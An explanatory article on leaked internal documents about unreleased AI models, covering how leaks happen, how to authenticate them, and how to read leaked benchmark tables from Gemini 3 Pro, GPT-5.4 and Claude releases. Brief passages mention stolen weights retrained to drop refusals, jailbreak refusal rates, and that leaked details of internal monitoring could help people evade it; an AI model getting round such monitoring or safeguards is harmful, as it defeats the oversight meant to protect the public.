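# Leaks of internal documents about unreleased AI models

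## How performance documents get out before a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Only a few companies, usually called labs, develop such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before a lab releases a new model to the public, its staff spend weeks or months testing it and writing up the results, including tables of benchmark scores, safety assessments and drafts of the launch announcement. Sometimes this material leaks, meaning that some of it reaches the public ahead of schedule or without the lab's permission, either by mistake or because someone wanted it made public.

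### From training to launch

Training comes in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In post-training, the lab turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Engineers save copies along the way and test those too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company offered only to selected partners, is unusually informative about this stage. Anthropic took "snapshots" at various points in training and also had a "helpful only" version, which has no safeguards at all. So there was never just one Mythos Preview to measure, and a score in an engineer's notes may describe a version that no customer will ever use. At this point the records are mostly training logs, snapshot scores and messages between researchers, and staff hold nearly all of them. (Anthropic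 also engages workers through outside data platforms to compare answers and attack its models, so some outsiders may see a model's output early on, though presumably not its scores.)

Internal evaluation overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do, whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and whether it behaves as its developers intend, which is roughly what the field means by alignment. Early signs of Mythos Preview's abilities worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of the kind, before letting employees use the model widely. That wider use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the 7 April date on the system card. OpenAI describes a similar alignment evaluation that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. During these weeks, evaluation reports and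 risk assessments accumulate, and some knowledge of the model spreads from the evaluation team to every employee who uses it at work.

Developers then share the model with outsiders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government bodies, to test for risks such as cyberattack, loss of control and chemical or biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In 2026 the US government told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American authorities had judged them secure, but then lifted this restriction for Britain, NDTV Profit reported in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Selected customers also get early access, which an Anthropic spokesperson called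 standard practice across the industry in a statement quoted in Mint's *Meet Claude Mythos*.

Outside testers write their own documents. On 8 April, a day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an external group, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. People outside the company therefore had successive versions of a performance document.

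Before a release, the lab drafts a model card or system card, which covers the model's test results, limits and safety findings. The one for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages. Anyone who had obtained it early would have had benchmark scores, the results of hacking tests and descriptions of bad behaviour by earlier internal versions in one file. Other staff write the announcement, the price list and the instructions for developers, and load them into the system that runs the company's website. Businesses that will sell the model or build on it need some of this material before launch, as do the reporters the lab briefs in advance.

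Companies often launch a model in steps. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI first opened the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". Anthropic published the full card for Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general sale. The length of the process also varies. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023.

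### Five routes out

The simplest route is a wrong access setting, which leaves a file that staff believe is private at an address anyone can open. Drafts about Claude Mythos leaked this way, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files, because Anthropic's publishing system made uploads public unless a user changed the setting, as Techzine explained in *Details leak on Anthropic's "step-change" Mythos model*.

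Sometimes a lab means to publish a document, but somebody posts it too soon, as happened with the model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A file posted a few hours early is probably the final text, while a draft exposed by a wrong setting may be one of several that the lab was still considering.

Labs also publish some of their software, and programmers have to update it for a new model before its release. These updates can reveal a name or a setting, as with the references to GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's public code. Such traces are good evidence that a new model is coming, but they seldom include information about its performance.

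Insider disclosure is a deliberate act by someone with authorised access, and it need not involve a document. For example, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

In an intrusion, someone without authorised access breaks in. For example, an attacker who took over an employee's account could copy a draft system card from a shared folder. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists theft and sabotage among the risks that earlier researchers have identified for models used inside labs.

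### Leaked documents, stolen weights and authorised previews

These documents, including the system card, only describe the model. The model itself consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and the software that runs them. Someone who steals the weights and has enough computing hardware can run the model out of the lab's sight and retrain it to drop its refusals. Headlines confuse the model with documents about it, as when Mint's said Anthropic had accidentally leaked an "unreleased AI model", though the material described in the article was a draft blog post and other unpublished web files.

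OpenAI's protections for Astra include checkpoint encryption, which makes saved copies of the weights unreadable to anyone without the key but would not protect a draft announcement in a web publishing system. Document leaks can still be harmful. Charnock and colleagues point out that details of specific safeguards, such as how a lab monitors its models internally, could reveal weaknesses to people who want to get past them.

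An authorised preview also gives the public information about an unreleased model, but the lab chooses which facts to release and when. OpenAI posted *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, two days before the launch began. *Path to Astra* reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the time when testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card was to give further detail on safety testing. Labs also choose what to show in demonstrations and when to hold them. According to Mills, one of Anthropic's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years, using a research version of Claude that the company had not released.

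Like previews, leaks can be selective, because an insider decides what to pass on. A leaked draft announcement is still advertising copy. A leaked evaluation report is a better guide to the model's performance, since it was written for colleagues.

### Why the period before release matters

Until a model is released, almost nobody outside the lab knows how it performs. This matters more when the lab is already using the model. Staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public could read a system card, and researchers now study this kind of use, which they call internal deployment.

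*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues find that too narrow, because labs also give sensitive work to models that customers can buy. They count any model that performs "privileged tasks" inside the lab, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can use it. The wider definition seems more realistic, since labs keep using models after releasing them. The important case for leaks is a model that does real work in the lab before outsiders have access to it, which both definitions cover.

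A model used inside a lab before release often has more freedom than the version customers later receive. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that comply with any request, read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Employees may also be able to rewrite a system's standing instructions. A lab that uses its best model in research is shaping the models everyone else will get later. Internal use can also affect people outside the lab more directly. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety events, including the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

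Outsiders can't check any of this the way they check a released product, through customer complaints, independent research, journalism and competitors' analysis. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. Leaks are the exception, which is a large part of why people pay attention to them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early primer on internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to the AI research community. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count testing before deployment among the areas where the public lacks information.

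Labs sometimes invite outsiders to test their internal models. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Such testers see only what the labs agree to show them, and a lab can decline to take part.

The period before release may also be getting longer, and some models may never be released. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep models that can do AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample was small, and these were forecasts. One participant described a compromise in which a lab keeps its strongest model internal and sells cheaper ones trained on that model's output. Mills found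 that by November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models entirely for internal use. If a lab did so, the public would depend for information on what the company published voluntarily, what the law required it to publish and what leaked.

### What people may want from a leak

Even when a lab exposes a file by accident, the people who find and publish it have motives. A security researcher may want credit for the discovery, or may only want the security flaw fixed. News outlets and social media accounts want readers, and extraordinary scores from an unreleased model attract them. These incentives don't make the material false, but they encourage people to publish it before anyone has checked it.

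A leaked claim that a new model far outperforms its predecessor can give a lab free publicity among customers and investors. That publicity is weak evidence that the lab arranged the leak, because an accidental leak would attract the same attention. Either kind of leak would also have the same drawbacks for the lab, including an embarrassing security failure and the loss of control over timing.

Rivals want competitive intelligence, and a modest leak can supply it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of learning about a new pretraining run well before the model's release. Rivals would also learn something about a lab's strategy from the share of computing power it devotes to its own research, and if they saw that share rise, they might feel compelled to speed up too.

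An insider may leak a document to warn people. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and some insiders wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Such a person may be sincere and also have a side in a dispute at work, which outside pressure could help them win. Anonymity protects sources, but it keeps readers from judging a particular source's motives.

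Finally, people can profit from seeing test results early. Unpublished results that a reasonable investor would consider important are what lawyers call material non-public information, and someone who had them could trade shares in a lab, a supplier or a competitor before the news broke. Shares in Anthropic, now a listed company, fell below their initial offering price for the first time in early trading on the day Mills's article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, which cites Yahoo Finance. The timing does not show that the article caused the fall or that anyone who knew about the article in advance traded on it.

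## Checking whether a leaked document is genuine

Before weighing the claims in a leaked document, it makes sense to check whether the lab produced the document. The five checks below help with this, and a reader can usually do them in order.

### The checks

The most useful fact is the address where the file first appeared. Normally only a lab's staff and contractors, or someone who has broken in, can put files on the lab's website, so a file found there is very likely the lab's. But anyone can put a lab's name near the start of an address that belongs to somebody else. The registered name is at the end of the host name, just before the first single slash. Large hosting services also keep many customers' files under one shared domain, so the account name in the address matters more than the domain, as with the Gemini 3 Pro card, which was in Google's cloud storage. A screenshot is much weaker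 evidence than a working link, because anyone can edit a web page on their own screen before taking the picture. Even a working link on the right domain doesn't show that the text is final.

A lab may take a leaked file down within hours, so the next step is to look for an archived copy. Services such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save the contents of a web address and record the time. A saved copy shows that the address returned that text at that time, which helps rule out later editing as well as forgery. The absence of a copy is little evidence against a document, because the page may have come down before anyone saved it, and public archives generally can't save pages behind a login.

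If several people each opened the original document, it is unlikely that one of them invented it. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the Mythos drafts, and Techzine reports that Fortune reviewed them before contacting Anthropic. When supposed copies surfaced online, The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted that they matched Fortune's account. However, a forger who controlled the page hosting the original could still fool everyone who opened it.

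A leaked document can also be compared with official information released later, although this doesn't help anyone who has to judge it on the day it leaks. A match is stronger evidence when the detail was hard to guess. A forger who writes that the next model will beat the last one at coding will usually be right, and when dozens of rumours are circulating, one will probably give the correct release date by luck. A mismatch doesn't prove the document is fake, because labs change names, prices and plans before a launch.

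Finally, someone can ask the lab. A confirmation nearly settles who wrote a document, because a company has little reason to accept responsibility for a forgery, but the contents may still be inaccurate. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model and called the leaked files early drafts, but its description of the model as a "step change" was still its own opinion of its product. "No comment" is almost useless as evidence, since companies say it about true and false rumours alike. Denials need close reading, because a document that a spokesperson calls "not official" may still have been written by employees.

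### How much a check should change the odds

It helps to put rough numbers on this. The following figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose that one in five documents of a certain kind is genuine. The prior odds, meaning the odds before any checking, are then 1 to 4. Suppose also that 60% of the genuine documents first appeared on the lab's own domain, while only 3% of the fakes did (because someone had hacked the site, say). Dividing 60 by 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 20, which means that this evidence turns up 20 times as often with genuine documents as with fakes. To update the odds, multiply them by the ratio:

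1/4 × 20 = 5, or odds of 5 to 1

Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. So one good check can move a reader from believing the document is probably fake to believing it is probably real, with a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The result depends heavily on how likely the document was to be genuine before the check. If only one document in a hundred were genuine, the same evidence would give odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 17%.

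A reader can multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, but only if it adds something to what they have already counted. Suppose the odds that a document is genuine are 1 to 4, and a screenshot of it has a likelihood ratio of 3. The screenshot brings the odds to 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. If thousands of people then repost it, the probability stays at about 43%, because they would probably have reposted a fake just as eagerly, so each repost has a ratio of about 1. Someone who saw three copies of the screenshot and counted each as independent evidence would multiply by 3 three times, get odds of 27 to 4, and wrongly conclude that the document is 87% likely to be genuine.

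An archived copy of a page adds little evidence if the reader has already verified the page's address, because it mostly confirms again where the page was hosted. Several news articles that all rely on one source likewise add little more than one of them would.

### The DeepMind "report"

In June 2026 people online discussed a "leaked Google DeepMind report". The claim came from a post quoting unnamed employees, and nobody has produced a document. Most of the checks are therefore impossible, because there is no file whose address anyone could inspect and no text to compare with later announcements.

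The employees may have been telling the truth. In July, half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees described poor morale to Axios as one cause of delayed models (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). One said, "We're behind." Gemini 3.5 Pro, then Google's most powerful model in development, was months late, according to Bloomberg. Google disputed that morale was causing shortfalls in its models and said it was losing AI staff at a lower rate than a year earlier.

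This reporting makes it easier to believe that employees were unhappy in June, but it is no evidence that a report exists. The people who spoke to Axios may include some of those quoted in the post, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. I think the word "report" is also somewhat misleading, because it suggests data, an author and some kind of internal approval.

### The Claude Fable 5 system card

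A purported system card for Claude Fable 5 circulated on 9 June 2026, and some people doubted that it was real. That was sensible before any announcement, since anyone can make a PDF that looks like a company's earlier ones. Anthropic then launched the model. The official card, which covers both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is dated 9 June.

The launch showed that the model existed under that name. It also made the early file more credible, because a forger would have needed to guess the name or hear it from someone. But a file can resemble the official card without being genuine, so authenticating a particular copy requires comparing its text with the card's. This is a demanding test, because the software developer Simon Willison gives the card's length as 319 pages (Willison, 2026), and nobody could guess that much text. The copy must also date from before the launch, because afterwards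 anyone could download the official card and claim to have had it earlier.

However, Anthropic revised the card two days later, on 11 June. It replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections and changed British spellings to American ones. It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated business, from "max effort" to "high effort". Someone comparing a genuine early copy with the revised card would therefore find the wrong model name on some charts, inconsistent spelling and a factual discrepancy, which people often take as signs of forgery.

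Some of the changes were substantive. On 10 June Willison quoted a passage in which Anthropic described new measures that limit Claude's usefulness to people developing rival frontier models, for example when they ask for help building pretraining systems. Anthropic's change notes of 11 June refer to the earlier version's account of these safeguards. The right comparison for an early file is therefore a quotation or saved copy from the first two days, not the current official version.

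### The GPT-5.4 traces

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 leaked in fragments rather than as a document. OpenAI develops part of Codex, its coding tool, in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 27 February 2026, an OpenAI engineer opened a pull request there, a proposed change for colleagues to review before adding it to the main code. The change would let sufficiently new models receive images at full resolution, and PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the draft set the cutoff at "GPT-5.4 or newer". OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-5.4. Screenshots spread immediately, and within hours the cutoff had changed to "gpt-5.3-codex or newer". OpenAI staff had also used force pushes, which overwrite a change's history. The newsletter Natural 20 counted seven in five hours.

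On 2 March another pull request appeared with a command to "toggle Fast mode for GPT-5.4". According to Natural 20, it came from a different engineer, and the model's name was gone within three hours.

Anyone who checks the code now will find little evidence of the leak. The surviving description of the image change in *Add under-development original-resolution view_image support* (Hawthorne, 2026) mentions only GPT-5.3-Codex, and the surviving description of the speed setting in *add fast mode toggle* (pash-openai, 2026) doesn't mention any model. The original wording survives mainly in screenshots and news reports, so a sceptic who looked only at the finished code could wrongly conclude that the leak was made up.

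An OpenAI employee also posted, then deleted, a screenshot showing GPT-5.4 in the menu where Codex users choose a model. The newsletter Natural 20 dates the post to 3 March, but PiunikaWeb described the deleted post in an article on 28 February, so the newsletter's date is probably wrong. Second-hand timelines of leaks often need checking against earlier reports.

The error message is the most interesting trace because it came from OpenAI's running systems. Noles (2026), in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)*, described hitting a cybersecurity block in Codex on the evening of 2 March. The model's name appeared in the message as "gpt-5.4-ab-arm1-1020-1p-codexswic-ev3". Noles took "ab" to mean an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions of a product, and "arm1" to mean a type of computer chip. But an "arm" is also a group in an experiment, so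 "ab-arm1" may mean the first test group. Apart from the "5.4", most of the decoding is guesswork. Noles thought Codex had become faster and more thorough, but was unsure which model was running and acknowledged that the improvement could be a placebo effect.

Together, this was strong evidence. The two code changes and the error message reached the public by different paths, and Noles reported that other users had seen nearly identical model names. PiunikaWeb had cautioned in February that the first mention might be a copying mistake or a placeholder, which was fair for one line of code but much harder to maintain by the evening of 2 March. OpenAI hinted at the model on 3 March and published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March. Its launch announcement described a fast mode for Codex and an "original" setting for image detail, the two features in the code changes.

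A rumour about the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, held up much worse. Wallstreetcn's *GPT-5.4 is rumored to launch next week!* (2026) put a claim of two million tokens (words or pieces of words) next to the news of the code change, which implied that both had the same source. No one has shown that they did, and the code changes dealt with images and speed. Near the top of the article, Gülen's *New GPT-5.4 model to feature "extreme" reasoning* (2026) attributed the figure to leaked code, and it noted only further down that OpenAI's code didn't corroborate it.

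A person with knowledge of the model told The Information that GPT-5.4's context window would be up to one million tokens, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *GPT-5.4 reportedly brings a million-token context window and an extreme reasoning mode* and Natural 20 repeated this, so three publications carried a claim from one source. The figure was about right, as OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.4*, gives the context window as 1,050,000 tokens. The same source also said the model would have an "extreme" reasoning mode. OpenAI's page lists no setting with that name, and its highest is "xhigh", so either the source's wording was loose or the plan changed.

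Even the correct number is a weaker guide to performance than it seems. OpenAI offered the million-token window in Codex only as an experiment, with 272,000 tokens as standard, and left the limits for GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT unchanged. The model also performed much worse as its window filled up. On one version of Graphwalks, which tests whether a model can trace connections through a large network described in its prompt, the model scored 93.0% on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.4% on prompts of 256,000 to one million.

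None of the code changes contained a test score, and nobody could have worked out the model's results from its version number. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems (27.1% against 18.8%), but slightly lower on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of conversations about health (62.6% against 63.3%). A similar leak followed in April, when a later PiunikaWeb (2026) article reported that some Codex users had briefly seen GPT-5.5 in their menus alongside names such as "arcanine" and "glacier-alpha". A leak can prove that a model exists without supporting any claim about its performance, so the model's existence and the performance claims need separate probability estimates.

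## Reading leaked benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The leaked Mythos drafts made claims about performance without giving figures. The model card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was briefly public before the model's launch in November 2025, had a full table of scores. Google released the official table later the same day, so readers can check the leaked one against it. Newer models now score much higher.

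### The card that appeared too early

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Earlier that day, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared at a public address in Google's cloud storage, and Google then removed it. Someone who kept an unofficial copy noted the publication time as 13:16 Central European Time and expected the release version "in a few hours". According to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025), an X user called cheaty posted a screenshot of the scores, with links to Google's page and an archived copy. In *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, Kellogg noted that the original link was dead but found an archived copy about an hour later.

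Removing the file achieved little, and programmers were soon discussing it on the forum Hacker News, in a thread also called *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). One of them noticed that the file's internal title included the date 18 November and the label "v2", which suggests that Google meant to publish it that day and had already revised it at least once. The card also listed Google Antigravity as a place to use the model. Nobody in the thread knew what that was, and the link led to Google's home page. Antigravity was a new coding platform, which Google announced with the model.

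### Comparing the leaked table with the official one

The card's scores were in an image, so text copies of the card lack them, but a Hacker News user and Kellogg each posted a transcription of the leaked table. The website of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has the official figures in a text table. *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (Willison, 2025) has a launch-day copy of the official figures, for which Gemini 3 Pro transcribed the scores from an image. Willison only spot-checked the result, but it matches DeepMind's table.

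The Hacker News transcription has 22 rows and covers four models: Gemini 3 Pro, its predecessor Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Of the 84 filled cells, 83 match the official table, including all of Gemini 3 Pro's scores. The exception is GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions that combine text and images. It is 80.8% in the transcription and 76.0% in the official table. The official table also has an extra row, in which Gemini 3 Pro scores 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam with web search and code.

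The 80.8% is probably not a copying error, because it appears in both transcriptions, which seem to have been made independently. Kellogg's has errors of its own, such as 0.147 instead of 0.145 for two models on a document-reading test. The correction increased Google's lead on MMMU-Pro from 0.2 points to 5.0, which looks convenient, but there are innocent explanations. For example, MMMU-Pro has more than one setting, and someone at Google may first have copied GPT-5.1's score from the wrong one. This is a guess, as the official table gives no reason for the change.

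The card's wording changed too. In the early copy, the section on harmful manipulation (whether the model could talk people into damaging beliefs or actions) said that Gemini 3 Pro "did not near alert thresholds". The version on Google DeepMind's server says it "does not reach" them, which is a weaker assurance because a model can come close to a threshold without reaching it. But that version also describes a feature that Google added after the launch, so the edit may have been made after the launch too. The early copy also called some of the training data "vetted", a word that has since been removed.

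BGR had warned that the leaked scores weren't official and that Google might update them. This was good advice, even though the only score that changed was a competitor's.

### What the scores measure

Three of the leaked results attracted particular attention:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (no tools) | 37.5% | 26.5% | 11.0 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 17.6% | 13.5 points |
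| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 88.1% | 3.8 points |

Humanity's Last Exam is a large collection of extremely hard questions, some with pictures, from many academic subjects. "No tools" means the model could not search the web or run code.

ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles. The model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* notes that the test's designers wanted puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, and that the test depends more on reasoning about unfamiliar problems than on stored knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had confirmed the results in this row, according to Google's label "ARC Prize Verified", so readers have to trust Google less here than elsewhere in the table.

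GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, according to CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer with a search engine. Specialists with PhDs get about 65% in their own field, and experts from other fields get 34%.

Benchmark percentages aren't comparable across tests. Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 was arguably more impressive than its 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored only 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 but 86.4% on GPQA Diamond.

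### How much of a gap could be luck

The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are a sample of all the similar questions that somebody could have written. With a different sample, each model would have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n questions, it is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives:

Gemini 3 Pro: √(0.919 × 0.081 / 198) = 0.0194, or 1.94 points

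GPT-5.1: √(0.881 × 0.119 / 198) = 0.0230, or 2.30 points

To find the standard error of the gap between them, square both numbers, add them and take the square root:

√(1.94² + 2.30²) = 3.0 points

The gap of 3.8 points is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they treat a gap as more than luck. If the two models were equally good at this kind of question, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. So the GPQA scores are only weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is the better model.

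This calculation treats the two runs as independent, as if the models had answered different questions. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison, which compares their results question by question, would be more precise. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which model is better, and there may be few of these because models often get the same questions wrong.

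Suppose Gemini 3 Pro got 182 questions right and GPT-5.1 got 174, with 10 answered correctly only by Gemini and 2 only by GPT-5.1. The standard error of the gap would then be about 1.7 points, and a gap of 4 points would be hard to explain by luck. If Gemini alone answered 22 correctly and GPT-5.1 alone answered 14, the totals would be the same, but the standard error would be back at 3.0 points and the comparison would again be inconclusive. A table of totals doesn't show which of these happened.

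The results on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 are much less fragile, because both tests have enough questions to put the gaps above two standard errors. By the same formula, that takes more than about 140 questions for the 11-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam and about 80 for the 13.5-point gap on ARC-AGI-2.

SWE-Bench Verified is at the other extreme, with 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2%, GPT-5.1 76.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 76.2%. The gap between the last two is equivalent to half a task. One reader in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* thread called Gemini "significantly behind" Claude. Another correctly replied that each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points.

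Google's table had no error margins, although some outside evaluators publish them. Vals AI's *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* (2025) gives one for each benchmark score, and they range from 0.29 to 5.30 points.

Looking at the whole table also helps. The leaked version had scores for both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 in 20 rows, and Gemini was ahead in 19 of them. If every row were a coin toss, Gemini would do that well about once in 50,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the rows aren't independent, since a model that is good at one science test tends to be good at another. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that a model saw the questions during training, which several people on Hacker News suspected, or that Google chose the rows with the result in mind.

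### Harness and settings

A model takes a benchmark through a harness, the software and tools that give it the questions, carry out its actions and control how much of its earlier work it can still see. Leaked tables often don't identify the harness, even though it can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on tasks they do by typing commands into a computer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% with the Terminus-2 harness and 77.3% with OpenAI's Codex harness. Google's own model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 68.5% with Terminus-2, so which company appears to be ahead depends on the harness used for GPT-5.3-Codex. If a leaked slide showed only the 77.3%, readers wouldn't know that the same model scored 64.7% with a different harness.

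The leaked Gemini 3 Pro card named the harness, Terminus-2, in its Terminal-Bench row. It listed Gemini 3 Pro at 54.2% and GPT-5.1 at 47.6%, but people on Hacker News pointed out that GPT-5.1-Codex, a coding version of OpenAI's model, was already at 57.8% on the benchmark's public leaderboard with OpenAI's own tool. A model's scores can still differ when the named harness is the same. Google's later table lists Gemini 3 Pro at 56.9%, also with Terminus-2.

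Scores also depend on whether the model could use tools. Web search and code execution raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 37.5% to 45.8%, but the official table has no scores with tools for rival models. Comparing the 45.8% with GPT-5.1's 26.5% without tools would make Google's lead look almost twice as large as it was. Search also creates a risk that the model will find the answers online. For a later set of scores, Google blocked websites that might contain benchmark results, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026).

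That note lists useful details that a table of scores leaves out. Most of its Gemini scores are "pass@1", meaning the model got one attempt at each question. But on a physics benchmark Google used "pass@8", which counts a question as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time would solve it at least once in eight independent attempts 83% of the time. Google used competitors' self-reported scores by default, but it ran many of the tests itself because no published scores existed. The numbers in one table may therefore come from different companies using different methods. Google also left out some results because a competitor's model had returned empty answers or timed out.

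The leaked Gemini 3 Pro card referred readers to a separate page for its methods, and the table specified a single attempt only for SWE-Bench Verified. Readers can sometimes infer more from the scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 174 correct answers make 87.9% and 175 make 88.4%. GPT-5.1's score of 88.1% therefore can't have come from one ordinary run, and presumably OpenAI or Google averaged several.

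It may also be unclear which version of a model the lab tested. As with Mythos Preview, it may have been a snapshot that customers never get. Models such as GPT-5.1 can also spend more or less time thinking before they answer, and the leaked table didn't give that setting. This may be why the evaluation company Artificial Analysis got a different result from Google on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Google had Gemini 3 Pro ahead of GPT-5.1 by 95% to 94%, while Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.1 ahead by 99% to 96%, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so either lead is less than one question.

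A benchmark score also depends on the version of the test. According to Google's model card, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one version of its cybersecurity test and none of the 13 in the next version. A leaker who shared only one of these results would badly mislead readers about how dangerous the model was.

Context can also disappear when people copy a document. In its table of safety results, Google marked improvements in green and regressions in red, so a plain-text copy has only a bare "-10.4%" for text safety, which readers could mistake for a decline. It was probably an improvement, because Google treats the small positive numbers below it in the card as losses. In another example, Kellogg's post states that none of the scores in Google's launch chart for Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of Gemini 3, involved tools. But in their part of the launch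 post *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind give Deep Think's 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 as a score "with code execution".

### Choosing the rivals and the tests

A company that makes its own benchmark table also chooses which competitors' models to include. Kellogg noticed that the leaked card left out GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI's more expensive model), xAI's Grok and all Chinese models. Google's launch charts later that day did include GPT-5 Pro. It scored 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, which reduced Google's lead over OpenAI from 11.0 points to 6.8. On ARC-AGI-2, however, GPT-5 Pro scored 15.8%, less than GPT-5.1, so leaving it out hadn't made Google's lead look larger on that test.

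A company can also omit tests on which its model does badly. Artificial Analysis found GPT-5.1 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely (74% to 70%), and on its own test of reasoning over long documents (75% to 71%). Google's table included neither test. Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, both beat Gemini 3 Pro on a test of using tools for telecoms customer service (93% to 87%). Google's table included a version of that test but left out those two models.

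Still, Google doesn't seem to have been very selective. It included SWE-Bench Verified, where its model came last of the three leading ones, and Kellogg thought the choice of tests left out little. Gemini 3 Pro led on all the other individual evaluations by Artificial Analysis, some by wide margins. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into a single index, ranked it first of the 147 models it was then tracking. The leaked table correctly showed which model was strongest overall, but some of its individual comparisons were close to worthless.

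### Where these benchmarks stand now

Gemini 3 Pro has since fallen to 55th of the 240 models on Epoch AI's list. The best ARC-AGI-2 score on that list is 95%, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a result that amazed people in November 2025 would now be poor for a leading model. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam is still only 55%.

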